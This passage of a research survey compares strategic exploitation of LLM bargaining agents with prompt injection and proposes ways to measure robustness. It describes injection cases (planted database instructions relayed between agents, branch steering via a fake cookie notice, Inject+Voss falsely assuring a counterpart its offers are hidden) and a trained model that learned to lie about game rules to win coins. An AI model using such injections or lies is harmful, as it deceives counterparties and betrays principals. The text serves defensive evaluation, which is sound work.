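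The computed trader started with a probability for every combination of values the other two players might have. It proposed the trade with the highest expected gain, and after each response it ruled out any combinations inconsistent with that response. Groups of three such traders achieved 74% to 80% of the greatest possible total gain. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 54% to 69%, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents achieved 42% to 45%. Both language models date from May 2024. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* also tried the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but they could not reliably propose valid trades.

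These figures do not measure exploitation, because each group contained only one kind of player. The proposals are better evidence of it. The computed traders usually asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused. The language models tended to offer more chips than they asked for, up to five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. A computed trader that played against two language models would probably receive many such offers. Running the same games with mixed groups would show how much it could gain from them.

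Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained a small model against a much larger one, much as the Go researchers had done. In their game, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player holds a hidden rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten coins in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests.

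The players earn the most in total if they reveal their hands honestly and let the winner take everything. Each wins about half the time, so each averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they average 27.5 each. When a greedy player met one trained to cooperate unconditionally, the greedy player averaged 50.6 and the cooperative one 17.5.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to earn as much as possible against a frozen copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model began to pull ahead after about 50 training steps, and the gap kept widening. It sometimes lied about the rules. For example, when it had scissors and gpt-oss-120b had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should get more of the coins, and gpt-oss-120b went along with it. A single training run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

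Both victims were running at low reasoning effort, and neither was a leading model at the time. A model that thought for longer might not forget that rock beats scissors. Even so, the experiment is the closest parallel to the Go attack, because a weaker system found a profitable weakness in a stronger one by practicing against it.

An opponent can learn to exploit others even if its developer did not intend it. When Piche and colleagues trained models against copies of themselves, each to maximize its own reward, every model family they tried became greedy in every game. A company that trains a selling agent purely on its own profits could end up with the same behavior.

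The attack failed against agents that had learned to reciprocate. Piche and colleagues trained these agents with a method called Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how an agent's actions affect the other player's results. The agents cooperated with cooperative players and retaliated against greedy ones. A new opponent trained against them found no way to profit from greed and ended up cooperating. Against players that were already greedy, the reciprocating agents averaged 26.2 points and their opponents averaged 30.0. Unconditional cooperators averaged only 17.5.

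This robustness is uncertain. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents instead, and the method failed on a model from another family. The search for weaknesses in the reciprocating agents also used only one kind of training, and KataGo's defenses had good results too until they faced a new opponent. Retaliation also works only if the two sides meet repeatedly and the agent can recognize who cheated it. A buying agent that deals with a different seller each time cannot punish one that cheats it.

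## How strategic exploitation differs from prompt injection

A seller can lure a bidding agent with free rounds, or exploit a model's habit of favoring one move by repeatedly playing the same side against it, without writing it any text. Prompt injection works only through text that the agent wrongly obeys. Developers already test agents for injection and build defenses against it, but that work probably does little to stop opponents from outplaying an agent.

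### Obeying a stranger and accepting a bad price

In the earlier example, a seller's hidden line gets a buying agent to pay $150 for an item worth $100. The agent breaks its limit because it follows the seller's instructions instead of its principal's.

The tuned seller, which has studied the agent, opens at $110 and then comes down to $99. The agent follows its instructions throughout and reads both offers correctly, but its principal gets only $1 of the $40 surplus.

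An auditor could detect the injection by comparing the agent's actions with its principal's instructions, but that comparison would show nothing wrong with the $99 purchase. To see the loss, the auditor would have to know what the item cost the seller or what another buyer would have paid.

The standard advice against prompt injection is to treat everything from outsiders as data, never as an instruction. An agent that summarizes emails can follow this rule because it doesn't need to do what the emails ask. A negotiating agent, however, has to act on what the other side tells it. Suppose an item is worth $100 to the buyer, who plans to stop at $80, and the seller says the item cost $85. If that is true, stopping at $80 loses a deal that could have gained the buyer up to $15. If it is false and the buyer raises its offer to $90, the buyer pays $10 more than it had to. Under the rule, the agent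 should not treat the seller's claim as an instruction, but it still has to decide how far to believe it.

Ordinary offers can also look like instructions. A seller might write "Pay $90 today and it's yours," which is grammatically a command. A filter that deleted every command from a stranger would also delete offers like this one.

### Three tests

We can compare the two cases by changing the market and asking whether the buyer still loses:

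| Change to the market | Seller who opens at $110 and concedes to $99 | Hidden line telling the agent to pay $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides can send only numerical offers | Loss remains | Loss disappears |
| The agent never takes outside text as an instruction | Loss remains | Loss disappears |
| Nobody lies | Loss remains | Loss may remain |

Restricting messages to numbers blocks prompt injection, because a field that accepts only a price has no room for a hidden command. The restriction doesn't affect the tuned seller, whose two offers are already numbers.

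Liang and Xu tried this restriction in their supply-contract negotiations. Removing natural language changed how the buyer and seller split the surplus, but the effect varied by model. With GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while with Google's mid-tier and flagship models the split shifted toward the seller. Buyers still did best with Alibaba's models and worst with OpenAI's. Nobody had optimized these models against each other, so the result shows that lopsided deals persist without natural language, but it doesn't establish that exploitation does.

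The agents trained for profit in *Used Car Salesbots?* provide better, though mixed, evidence. Without messages, the trained buyer lost almost all of its price advantage, while the trained sellers kept theirs but hardly ever closed a deal. So some exploitation depends on messages even when they contain no planted command. In the matching games that Foster gave to six current models, by contrast, the players exchanged no messages, so the opponent's calculated advantage came entirely from the models' choices.

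If an agent could always tell its principal's instructions from a stranger's text, prompt injection in the strict sense would be impossible, but the tuned seller's tactic would work just as well. The agent accepted $99 because it tends to say yes after a concession, not because it mistook the seller's offer for an order.

A ban on lying would not affect the tuned seller, which made two offers and stated no facts. It would not clearly cover the hidden line either, because a bare command is not a statement and cannot be false. But most injections do involve a lie about who is speaking, such as the text posing as a system instruction in Microsoft's restaurant market. An agent that knew the seller had written the line would have less reason to obey it, though a sufficiently compliant model might obey anyway.

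### What CaMeL guarantees

The best-known attempt at perfect separation is CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It splits the agent's work between two language models. A bargaining agent built this way might work as follows:

1. The planning model sees only the principal's request, which is to buy the item for at most $100. It writes a short program that asks the seller for a price, accepts anything up to $100, and otherwise offers $60 and asks again, up to five times.
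2. A second model, which cannot take any actions, reads the seller's replies and returns each price as a number.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of which values came from outside, and checks every action against security policies, such as a rule that money may go only to this seller.

The planning model never sees the seller's text, so nothing in that text can add a step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this property, control-flow integrity, as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the program takes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, and that agents did about as well on their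 tasks with it as without it.

The hidden line might fool this agent's second model into reporting a price of $150, but the program would respond with a counteroffer of $60. The tuned seller quotes $110, receives the counteroffer, quotes $99 and makes the sale. The program runs exactly as the planning model wrote it, the payment goes to the right seller, and the sale breaks no policy. CaMeL guarantees that the agent follows its plan, but not that the plan is a good way to bargain.

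Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found a related gap when they adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their planning model writes a program with about 40 branches to cover whatever might appear. An attacker cannot add a branch but can try to make the agent take an existing one that serves the attacker's purpose. They call this "branch steering". In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Closing cookie notices was a routine part of the plan, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site.

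Branch steering still requires the attacker to deceive the model that reads the screen. However, a seller can steer a bargaining program that accepts any price up to $100 by accurately stating a price in that range.

Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the agent's task and tools and can roughly predict its plan. A seller who rents the same planning model as a buyer could roughly predict that buyer's plan too. A buyer that follows a fixed plan might then be easier to exploit than one that improvises, much as Ye and colleagues' fixed trading rule was easier to predict than a randomized one. Nobody seems to have tested this.

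CaMeL's policies could help keep the reservation price secret, since the interpreter could mark it as private and block any message that contains it. But almost every sensible counteroffer depends partly on the reservation price. A policy that blocked everything derived from it would stop the agent from bargaining, and a looser one would let the seller infer the reservation price from the agent's concessions.

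Signed payments have the same gap. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses cryptographic signatures to secure payments and record what the user has authorized. It does not control how the agent chooses a product, so an overpriced purchase can have a valid signature. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports that adversarial text in product descriptions could still influence how agents ranked the products.

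### When one agent passes text to another

CaMeL's guarantee against injection also has a limit that matters for trading systems made up of several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three GPT-5.2 agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the same information to an outside address.

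Both the agent that read the database and the coordinating agent that received the planted text treated it as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats whatever the coordinating agent writes as its user's instructions, so it followed the planted line and sent the email. A shopping system that copies a seller's text into a request to a separate payment agent could fail in the same way.

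Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels. In tests with five models, published in October 2026, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 12.9% is a useful recent figure for agents without this kind of defense, but the benchmark extends AgentDojo, whose standard attacks are fixed in advance. An attacker who revised the attack after each attempt might do much better.

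The fix closes the gap completely in these tests, but it would not prevent the $99 purchase. It ensures that the payment agent can tell which words came from the seller, and the seller in that purchase had no need to disguise them.

### The case for one common problem

The strongest parallel between the two weaknesses is that tests can easily miss them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around a model's own rules. In the originally reported tests, most of the defenses stopped almost all attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defense and put real effort into beating it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and none of the 12 proved robust.

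The Go program KataGo played well against ordinary opponents but lost to adversaries trained to exploit it. Later defenses stopped those attacks but were beaten by new ones. A bargaining agent that has met only ordinary counterparties may likewise fail against one built to exploit it.

Prompt injection and strategic exploitation both require testing against adversaries who adapt, but they are different weaknesses, and testers look for different things. An injection either makes the agent do something its principal did not ask for or fails, so the ideal success rate is zero. Bargaining has no equivalent target, because any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value leaves at least one side with less than it could have had.

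The cases between a command and a price provide a better argument. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, includes both ends of the range. In one attack, an agent that is supposed to read a web page runs user-management commands in Slack because of a made-up "compliance protocol". In another, a shopping agent's task stays the same, but persuasive text in search results and on product pages leads it to choose options two to three times as expensive as it otherwise would. One agent bought an Under Armour item for $49.99 after seeing prices as low as $13.71 and reading text that included the claim that premium products last three times longer.

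The benchmark classes this text as an injection, but it contains no instruction to disobey anyone. A market where agents could exchange only numbers would remove the text. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop it from working, because the agent could treat the claim purely as data and still find it convincing. A ban on lying would prevent the loss only if the claim is false. If a premium item really did last three times longer, this one would cost only about a fifth more per year of use, which many buyers would accept.

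Invented facts, such as a fake award or a false story about a company, change what the agent believes, and the agent then does what its principal would want if those facts were true. Separating instructions from data does not prevent this. To defend against such claims, the agent needs evidence from another source, which neither bargaining skill nor detecting commands provides.

The boundary also depends on how much freedom the principal allows. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) studied injections in a simulated online shop with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a test of induced purchases, the user's original request described the task as urgent and gave the agent permission to complete the purchase with the account's saved details. Removing either element lowered the attack's success rate, by 11.8 percentage points in one case and 16.7 in the other. An agent told to buy "a good laptop, quickly"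 can buy the attacker's laptop without breaking its instructions, which it could not do if told to buy a particular model at a particular price.

The two weaknesses may also share a cause. Training a model to help whoever is writing to it may make it too quick to obey strangers and to concede to them. The Vending-Bench results are consistent with this. When Anthropic left out the training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, Claude Opus 4.8 became easier to scam and worse at negotiating. However, the scams were not prompt injections, and the omitted training covered both skills, so the two declines may have had separate causes.

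The distinction between strategic exploitation and prompt injection can seem unimportant to the principal, because an opponent will use whatever works. Mao and colleagues describe 12 ways a failure in one part of a trading system causes harm in another, including injected text that triggers an unauthorized trade. A seller could also use an injection to learn an agent's limit and then bargain honestly up to it, and someone did almost exactly that in a 2025 competition.

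### Bargaining and injection under one scoring rule

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT-led competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, producing more than 180,000 negotiations. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, so each completed 392 negotiations per scenario. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any differences in results came from the prompts.

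The scoring combined four things:

- how much value the agent got for itself
- how much the two sides created together, in the contracts with several terms
- how satisfied the other side was, according to a standard questionnaire that a language model filled in
- how few messages the agent needed

Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt for warmth and dominance. Warm agents and their counterparts both did better on average, mainly because they reached more deals. In the deals they completed, warm agents earned fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents earned more from completed deals but ended more negotiations without a deal. These are correlations across prompts that people chose to write, so warm prompts may have differed in other ways, such as being more carefully written.

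MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which had instructions to lie, threaten and win at any cost. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much for itself. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the best possible terms. It did well on deals, value and satisfaction.

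The injection came from an agent called "Inject+Voss", which asked its counterpart to list its first, second and best final offers and assured it that the answers "will not be visible to me". If the counterpart complied, Inject+Voss accepted the last offer on the list. Otherwise it answered every proposal with "How am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation coach Chris Voss.

In the chair scenario, the buyer could get a similar chair from a store for $120, and the seller could sell the chair to the store for $40. That left $80 of surplus. In a published transcript, a buyer opened at $100. The seller, Inject+Voss, asked for the list, and the buyer gave $100, $110 and $120. Inject+Voss took the $120, which gave it the entire surplus.

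| Agent | Approach | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| NegoMate | Long private preparation before bargaining | Overall winner: first in points earned, second in counterpart satisfaction, third in value created |
| Inject+Voss | Tricks counterparts into listing their offers | Second in value claimed; bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction |
| Therapist 2.0 | Warm and dominant | Did well on deals, value claimed and created, and satisfaction |
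| The Art of the Deal | Dominant and hostile | Many failed negotiations; little value claimed |

The scoring rule explains much of this order. Inject+Voss performed well but ranked lower overall because the score included satisfaction. A principal who cared only about the price and would never meet the seller again would have preferred it to nearly every other entry, so its lower ranking doesn't show that injection is unprofitable.

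Ordinary bargaining could also extract as much as the injection did. In another published transcript, Therapist 2.0 sold the chair for $126 and a small cushion, $6 more than the price of a chair at the store that the buyer itself had mentioned. Therapist 2.0 bluffed that $125 was lower than it could go, but it used no trick to make the buyer reveal its limit. The researchers picked these two transcripts as illustrations, so they don't establish which method earns more in general. They do show two agents on the same model losing all they could have gained from the deal, one through an injection and the other through persistent haggling.

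Pungas, who created Inject+Voss, writes in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'* that a plain question often worked as well as the injection, so the injection may not have been necessary. He would tell the other agent that he had lost the paper with its offers and ask for a reminder, and its answer was usually close to its limit. He also made steadily worse proposals, adding absurd extras such as bags of chips and wedding invitations, until he found the other agent's bottom line. Some tricks failed, including attempts to convince an agent that it had already offered a better price. Pungas works for Pactum, which sells negotiation software, and says he won the category for most value claimed, although the paper puts Inject+Voss second on that measure.

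An agent that reveals its price limit when a counterparty politely asks has bargained badly, but it has not broken any rule unless its principal told it to keep the limit secret. If a fake system message gets the agent to reveal the limit, we call it an injection. For secrets, the two weaknesses are very similar, and a test that used only fake system messages would miss an agent that reveals them when asked politely.

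Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as saying that AI negotiators "can be exploited in ways humans cannot be exploited". That is fair for the fake message, which a person would probably recognize as inappropriate. But the competition made such tricks unusually easy. The model, GPT-4o-mini, was a small one from 2024. The organizers told it to forget everything it knew about negotiation and rely on the participant's prompt, and they chose settings that made it follow instructions closely. According to Pungas, the system also passed the other side's messages to the model in the same form as a user's messages, so the model had little to distinguish them by.

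Participants had time to refine their prompts, and Pungas looked for weaknesses by trial and error, so Inject+Voss was partly an optimizing opponent. But it was only one entry, and it targeted GPT-4o-mini agents in general rather than a particular agent. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically test injection or other AI-specific tactics.

### Do the two weaknesses go together?

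Some programs that are immune to prompt injection have still lost heavily to opponents who studied them. The Go program KataGo takes board positions as input, and the trading bot jaredfromsubway apparently followed fixed rules, so neither could mistake data for instructions. Exploitability therefore does not come only from the way language models read text.

Among language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example of having one property without the other. It resisted nearly every manipulative description in Microsoft's simulated market, but in some conditions it took the first offer every time. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), the same model failed 90% of the tests in which the price changed on the way to checkout and 27% of those in which the shop slipped extra items into the cart, even with a prompt meant to guard against such tricks.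 These tricks deceive the agent without giving it commands, and it could have avoided them by noticing the new total and stopping.

In Wang and Saxena's stock-trading experiments, fabricated market information changed the agent's decisions far more often than planted instructions did. False information falls between prompt injection and strategic exploitation, but the result shows that an agent that rarely follows planted instructions can still be seriously vulnerable to other kinds of manipulation.

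Nearly all this evidence comes from agents that resist planted commands but lose money in other ways. To show that resisting commands and bargaining well are fully separate, we would also want an agent that bargains well against trained opponents but obeys planted commands. The Qwen buyer that learned to open at $10 would be a good candidate, because its training rewarded low prices and did not involve planted commands. Nobody has reported testing it for prompt injection.

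No published study seems to have measured resistance to both prompt injection and strategic exploitation across many models and correlated the two, though one may exist because the literature is growing fast. Microsoft's market experiment comes closest. GPT-4o did badly on both injection and first offers, GPT-4.1 did comparatively well on both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on one and badly on the other. Three models are far too few to establish a correlation, and nobody in the experiment had optimized against the models' tendency to take the first offer.

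Newer benchmarks could measure resistance to strategic exploitation, which is half of the comparison. *CAVEAT* (2026) keeps the shopper's request the same while changing the shop's incentives, and checks whether the agent still buys the best product for the user from the full catalog. It can detect, for example, an agent that stops searching too soon. Running the same models through an injection benchmark would give each model a pair of scores. Even a strong correlation between the scores would not show that training against injection makes an agent harder to outbargain, since greater general capability might improve both.

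## How to measure robustness to strategic opponents

In rock-paper-scissors, anyone can work out the best response to a known strategy with simple arithmetic. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) explains that finding the exact best response requires going through every possible course of the game, which is impractical in large games. A free-text negotiation has far too many possible courses for this, so researchers instead train or search for an opponent and measure how much worse the agent does against it than against ordinary counterparties.

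A full test has five steps:

1. Choose a game whose fair or equilibrium outcome the tester can compute.
2. Record what the agent earns against ordinary counterparties.
3. Train or search for an opponent against this particular agent.
4. Report the agent's loss at several sizes of the opponent's budget.
5. After any fix, build new opponents against the fixed agent.

### The game and the baseline

The auctions and other games in *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* suit the first step because their equilibria have known formulas. Price haggling has many equilibria, and Piche and colleagues note that a worst-case guarantee is hard even to define in such games. The tester can still set the seller's cost and the buyer's value, so that the surplus is known, and use the share the agent ordinarily gets as the baseline.

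The ordinary counterparties should be several different models that nobody has tuned against the agent. Some can be unpleasant. Liu and colleagues instructed sellers to beg or to insult the buyer, and their untrained Qwen buyer did worse against both than against a normal seller. But a seller that follows a fixed instruction has not adapted to the agent, so it belongs in step 2 and cannot replace step 3.

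### Searching for an opponent

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi et al., 2026) comes closest so far to a full test. The target agent stays the same. The opponent is GPT-5.2 with a prompt, and a search program writes variations of that prompt, plays several games with each, keeps the most profitable and varies them again. The search receives only the opponent's profit, with no examples of attacks and no judgment of the conversation.

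In one of their four games, two players divide 100 points and each has a cost of 30, which leaves a surplus of 40. Either player can refuse and get zero. The averages over 20 games were as follows:

| Target agent | Opponent's profit before search | Opponent's profit after search | Target's profit after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
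| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

Before the search, all six targets looked like competent bargainers, each getting about half the surplus. Afterwards, each lost money on average, although it could have refused to make a deal. The targets are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

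A test should report both sides' profits and the number of deals, as the last row shows. For the first five targets, the two profits after the search add up to 40, so every game must have ended in a deal. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26, which implies a deal in only 13 of the 20 games, if both figures come from the same games. GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points in each of those 13. Kimi-K2 lost far less, although GPT-5.2 looks like the most robust target if we go only by what the opponent gained.

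### Why a trained opponent gives only a lower bound

Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, but a search may find only a weaker one, so its result is a lower bound. Against the rock-heavy player from the first section, always playing paper gains 0.25 per round and always playing rock gains nothing. If a search ends with an opponent who plays paper 60% of the time and rock 40%, that opponent gains 0.15 per round, and the tester learns that the player's exploitability is at least 0.15. If the search finds no opponent who gains anything, the tester learns only that exploitability is at least zero.

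*Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, treats its result as a lower bound on how exploitable the program is, since a better exploiter than the network trained to attack it might exist. One remedy is to attack in several ways. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies large groups of simulated agents without language models, builds three opponents by different methods and reports the most successful. A tester of bargaining agents could likewise use prompt search, reinforcement learning and a simple computed strategy.

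The winning opponent also has to play new games before anyone reports its score. A search through hundreds of candidates will favor lucky ones, so the winner's score from the search is probably too high and may exceed the true maximum.

In bargaining, the lower bound applies to the opponent's profit, and the agent's loss may not rise with that profit. A clumsy, greedy seller may ruin many deals, while a more skilled one may close them and leave the buyer better off. If an opponent refuses every offer, it makes no profit, but the agent loses everything it would have earned. Evaluators should therefore report what the opponent was trying to maximize.

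### The opponent's budget

The small model that Piche and colleagues trained against gpt-oss-120b did badly at first and pulled ahead only after about 50 training steps. A test that stopped after 40 steps would not have revealed this weakness in gpt-oss-120b. A score measured after only one amount of training is therefore hard to interpret, and a series of scores is much more informative. For instance, an agent might keep $20 of a $40 surplus before the opponent has practiced, $19 after it has practiced 100 times, $14 after 1,000 and $12 after 10,000.

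It helps to give the budget in money too, because a real seller would weigh it against the return. If each practice negotiation costs 10 cents, 10,000 of them cost $1,000. A seller who then gains an extra $8 per sale recovers that after 125 sales, which is cheap for a shop with thousands of customers using the same agent. If the seller's gain stops growing as the budget increases, the agent may have no further weaknesses to find, or the search may be stuck.

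### New opponents after a fix

The Go program KataGo shows what step 5 can reveal. After the first successful attack, its developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions taken from the attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the program then became immune to the original opponent, but lost again after the researchers trained that opponent further. The renewed attack needed more computing for each percentage point of win rate, so the fix had made KataGo harder to attack. Showing this improvement requires a budget curve, because a single win rate doesn't include how much computing the attack used.

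Continuing the old opponent's training may not be enough, because further training tends to produce variations on its existing strategy. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes another opponent that beat KataGo's December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. This opponent won without using a ring of stones, by repeatedly getting KataGo to give away two stones. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

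Tests of language model agents often leave out opponents that have practiced against the finished agent, which are harder to withstand than unfamiliar ones. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained two small models to protect their principals' interests, including private information, in conversations with a Qwen3.5 opponent, then tested them against Claude Haiku 4.5, which they had not faced in training. For one of them, Qwen3-4B, training reduced leaks by 43 percentage points against the Qwen opponent and by 38 points against Haiku. The model had therefore learned more than how to handle one opponent, though Haiku had not practiced against it.

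Wang and colleagues tried to fix the target agents by adding warnings to their prompts, but tested this fix mainly against the opponent whose attacks had inspired the warnings. In preliminary tests against opponents found through new searches, most of the fixed agents held up, but a minority needed more rounds of the same fix.

### Separating bargaining from injected instructions

Wang and colleagues report that the opponents in *Profit is the Red Team*, which could write anything, relied mostly on negotiating tactics such as urgency and invented constraints. Yet three of the four sample messages are disguised as official notices. One, in an auction, told the other bidder that the system would treat any bid above 3 as an error and change it to zero. The profits therefore combine the effects of hard bargaining with those of something close to prompt injection.

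A tester can separate them by restricting what the opponent may send. Here is an invented example with a surplus of $40:

| What the agent faces | Agent keeps | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponents | $20 | |
| Optimized opponent, numbers only | $12 | $8 |
| Optimized opponent, free text without injected instructions | $9 | $11 |
| Injected instructions, ordinary bargaining | $17 | $3 |
| Optimized opponent with everything allowed | $5 | $15 |

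The opponent's offers alone cost this agent $8, and adding persuasive text costs it another $3. Perfect protection against injection would save the agent $3 if the opponent otherwise bargains normally. If the opponent combines offers, persuasive text and injection, the same protection would save $4, leaving the agent with $9 instead of $5. The other $11 of the $15 loss would remain.

The difference between $3 and $4 is the interaction, the part of the loss that appears only when the two methods work together:

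interaction = 15 − 11 − 3 = $1

A positive interaction could arise if an injection reveals the agent's limit and the opponent then bargains up to it. A negative interaction would mean that both methods mostly take the same money. For instance, an agent that has already given up nearly all its surplus to a hard bargainer has little left for an injection to take.

For such a table to be meaningful, the tester must optimize the injected text as much as the bargaining. Otherwise, the comparison will favor whichever attack the tester worked on harder. The tester must also decide beforehand what counts as an injected instruction. A workable rule is to exclude any message that claims to come from someone other than the counterparty or refers to the agent's own instructions, and to discard opponents that break the rule during the search.

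The agent may also bargain differently when nobody can write text, as some models did in Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations. The table above assumes that the agent keeps $20 against ordinary opponents with or without text. If it kept $22 against them without text, the first loss would be $10 instead of $8.

The tester can also check whether the search was strong enough. An opponent that may send any message can copy the best numbers-only opponent, so it should be able to earn at least as much. If the best one found earns clearly less, the free-text search was too weak, and the tester should run it for longer.

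### TERMS-Bench

*TERMS-Bench*, published in May 2026, is the most careful existing tool for the first two steps. The agent's counterparty is a program whose settings for reservation price, urgency and attitude are hidden from the agent but known to the tester. The program sets every offer, and GPT-5.2 puts it into words but cannot change it. Because the rules are known, the researchers can compute nearly the best possible play and compare each agent with it. No other language model has to judge the result, which the researchers describe as making the environment the verifier.

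Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations, with the same random draws. In a third of them no profitable deal was possible, and the benchmark scores these separately. In the rest, an agent's share of the available surplus equals its deal rate multiplied by its share in completed deals:

| Agent | Share of available surplus | Deal rate | Share in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% |
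| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 61.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% |
| Fixed rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each time | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% |

ByteDance's Doubao closed more deals than any other language model but earned less than all of them except GPT-4o-mini. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers retested 11 models with prices based on 831 Amazon products, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

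The benchmark also contains part of a channel test. Some counterparts write messages that reveal their attitude, while others with the same economic behavior write neutral ones. An agent that interprets messages well should profit from the revealing ones. All 13 models captured less of the surplus when the messages were revealing, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear for nine of them. *TERMS-Bench* suggests that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much. The messages did not affect what the counterparts would accept, so the agents lost this surplus by reacting to the text.

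One of the six types of counterpart is called "adversarial", and most agents earned the least against it. It bargains hard and writes pressuring messages, but its settings are the same for every agent, so it is not an optimizing opponent, and neither are the suppliers in Vending-Bench 2. The counterparts never take back a concession, and they walk away only from offers beyond their limit. An agent that holds out for a price just inside that limit risks running out of rounds, but the seller will not leave out of impatience. The scores may therefore be too favorable to stubborn agents.

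The benchmark should be easy to turn into a test of exploitability. A few parameters determine how fast the counterpart concedes and what it accepts, so someone could search for the settings that earn the most against each agent. This would supply the numbers-only opponent in the table above.

### The 2025 meta-game

An alternative is to have many agents play one another and then analyze the choice of agent as a game. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine language model variants and several rule-based and trained bargainers, which negotiated over how to divide sets of items. In this "meta-game", each move is the choice of an agent, and the payoffs are averages from the actual negotiations. An equilibrium is a mix of agents from which nobody would gain by switching to another agent in the pool.

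An agent's regret is how much less it earns against that mix than the best choice would. (This differs from the regret of bidding software, which compares a player's options over time.) Suppose a pool contains three agents with these invented payoffs, out of a surplus of 40:

| | Against Tough | Against Soft | Against an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Soft | 10 | 20 | 15 |
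| Eager | 5 | 18 | 11.5 |

Tough and Soft do equally well against an even mix of the two, so the mix is an equilibrium. Eager's regret is 15 − 11.5, or 3.5.

Smithline and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable models, while a rigid, untuned strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. However, their exploitability measure covers only opponents in the pool, and GPT-4o was later easily exploited in Microsoft's simulated market.

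Adding a tuned opponent to the pool might not change an agent's regret either. Suppose a seller takes 39 of the 40 from Eager but does badly against Tough and Soft. Nobody in the equilibrium mix would switch to it, because the mix contains no Eager agents to exploit. Eager's regret would stay at 3.5 even though a specialist could take almost everything from it. Regret in a meta-game is useful for choosing among agents in a mixed population, but individual payoffs matter more to a principal whose agent will meet specialists, so the tester should look for the worst result in each agent's row.

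### Arbitrage against inconsistent forecasts

A tester can sometimes directly compute a strategy that profits against an agent that trades on its own probability estimates. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ask how much guaranteed profit a trader could make from a model whose forecasts contradict one another.

Say a model puts the chance that a bill passes at 50% and the chance that it fails at 60%. The measure treats these as prices that a trader can move. Moving a probability from p to q earns the trader ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. Here the trader moves the first price down to about 45% and the second to about 55%:

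- If the bill passes, the trader loses 10.7 cents on the first price and gains 11.7 cents on the second.
- If it fails, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 cents on the second.

The profit is only about one cent either way because each price moves against the trader as they trade. A model that bought unlimited contracts at its stated prices would pay $1.10 for a pair that always pays out $1.

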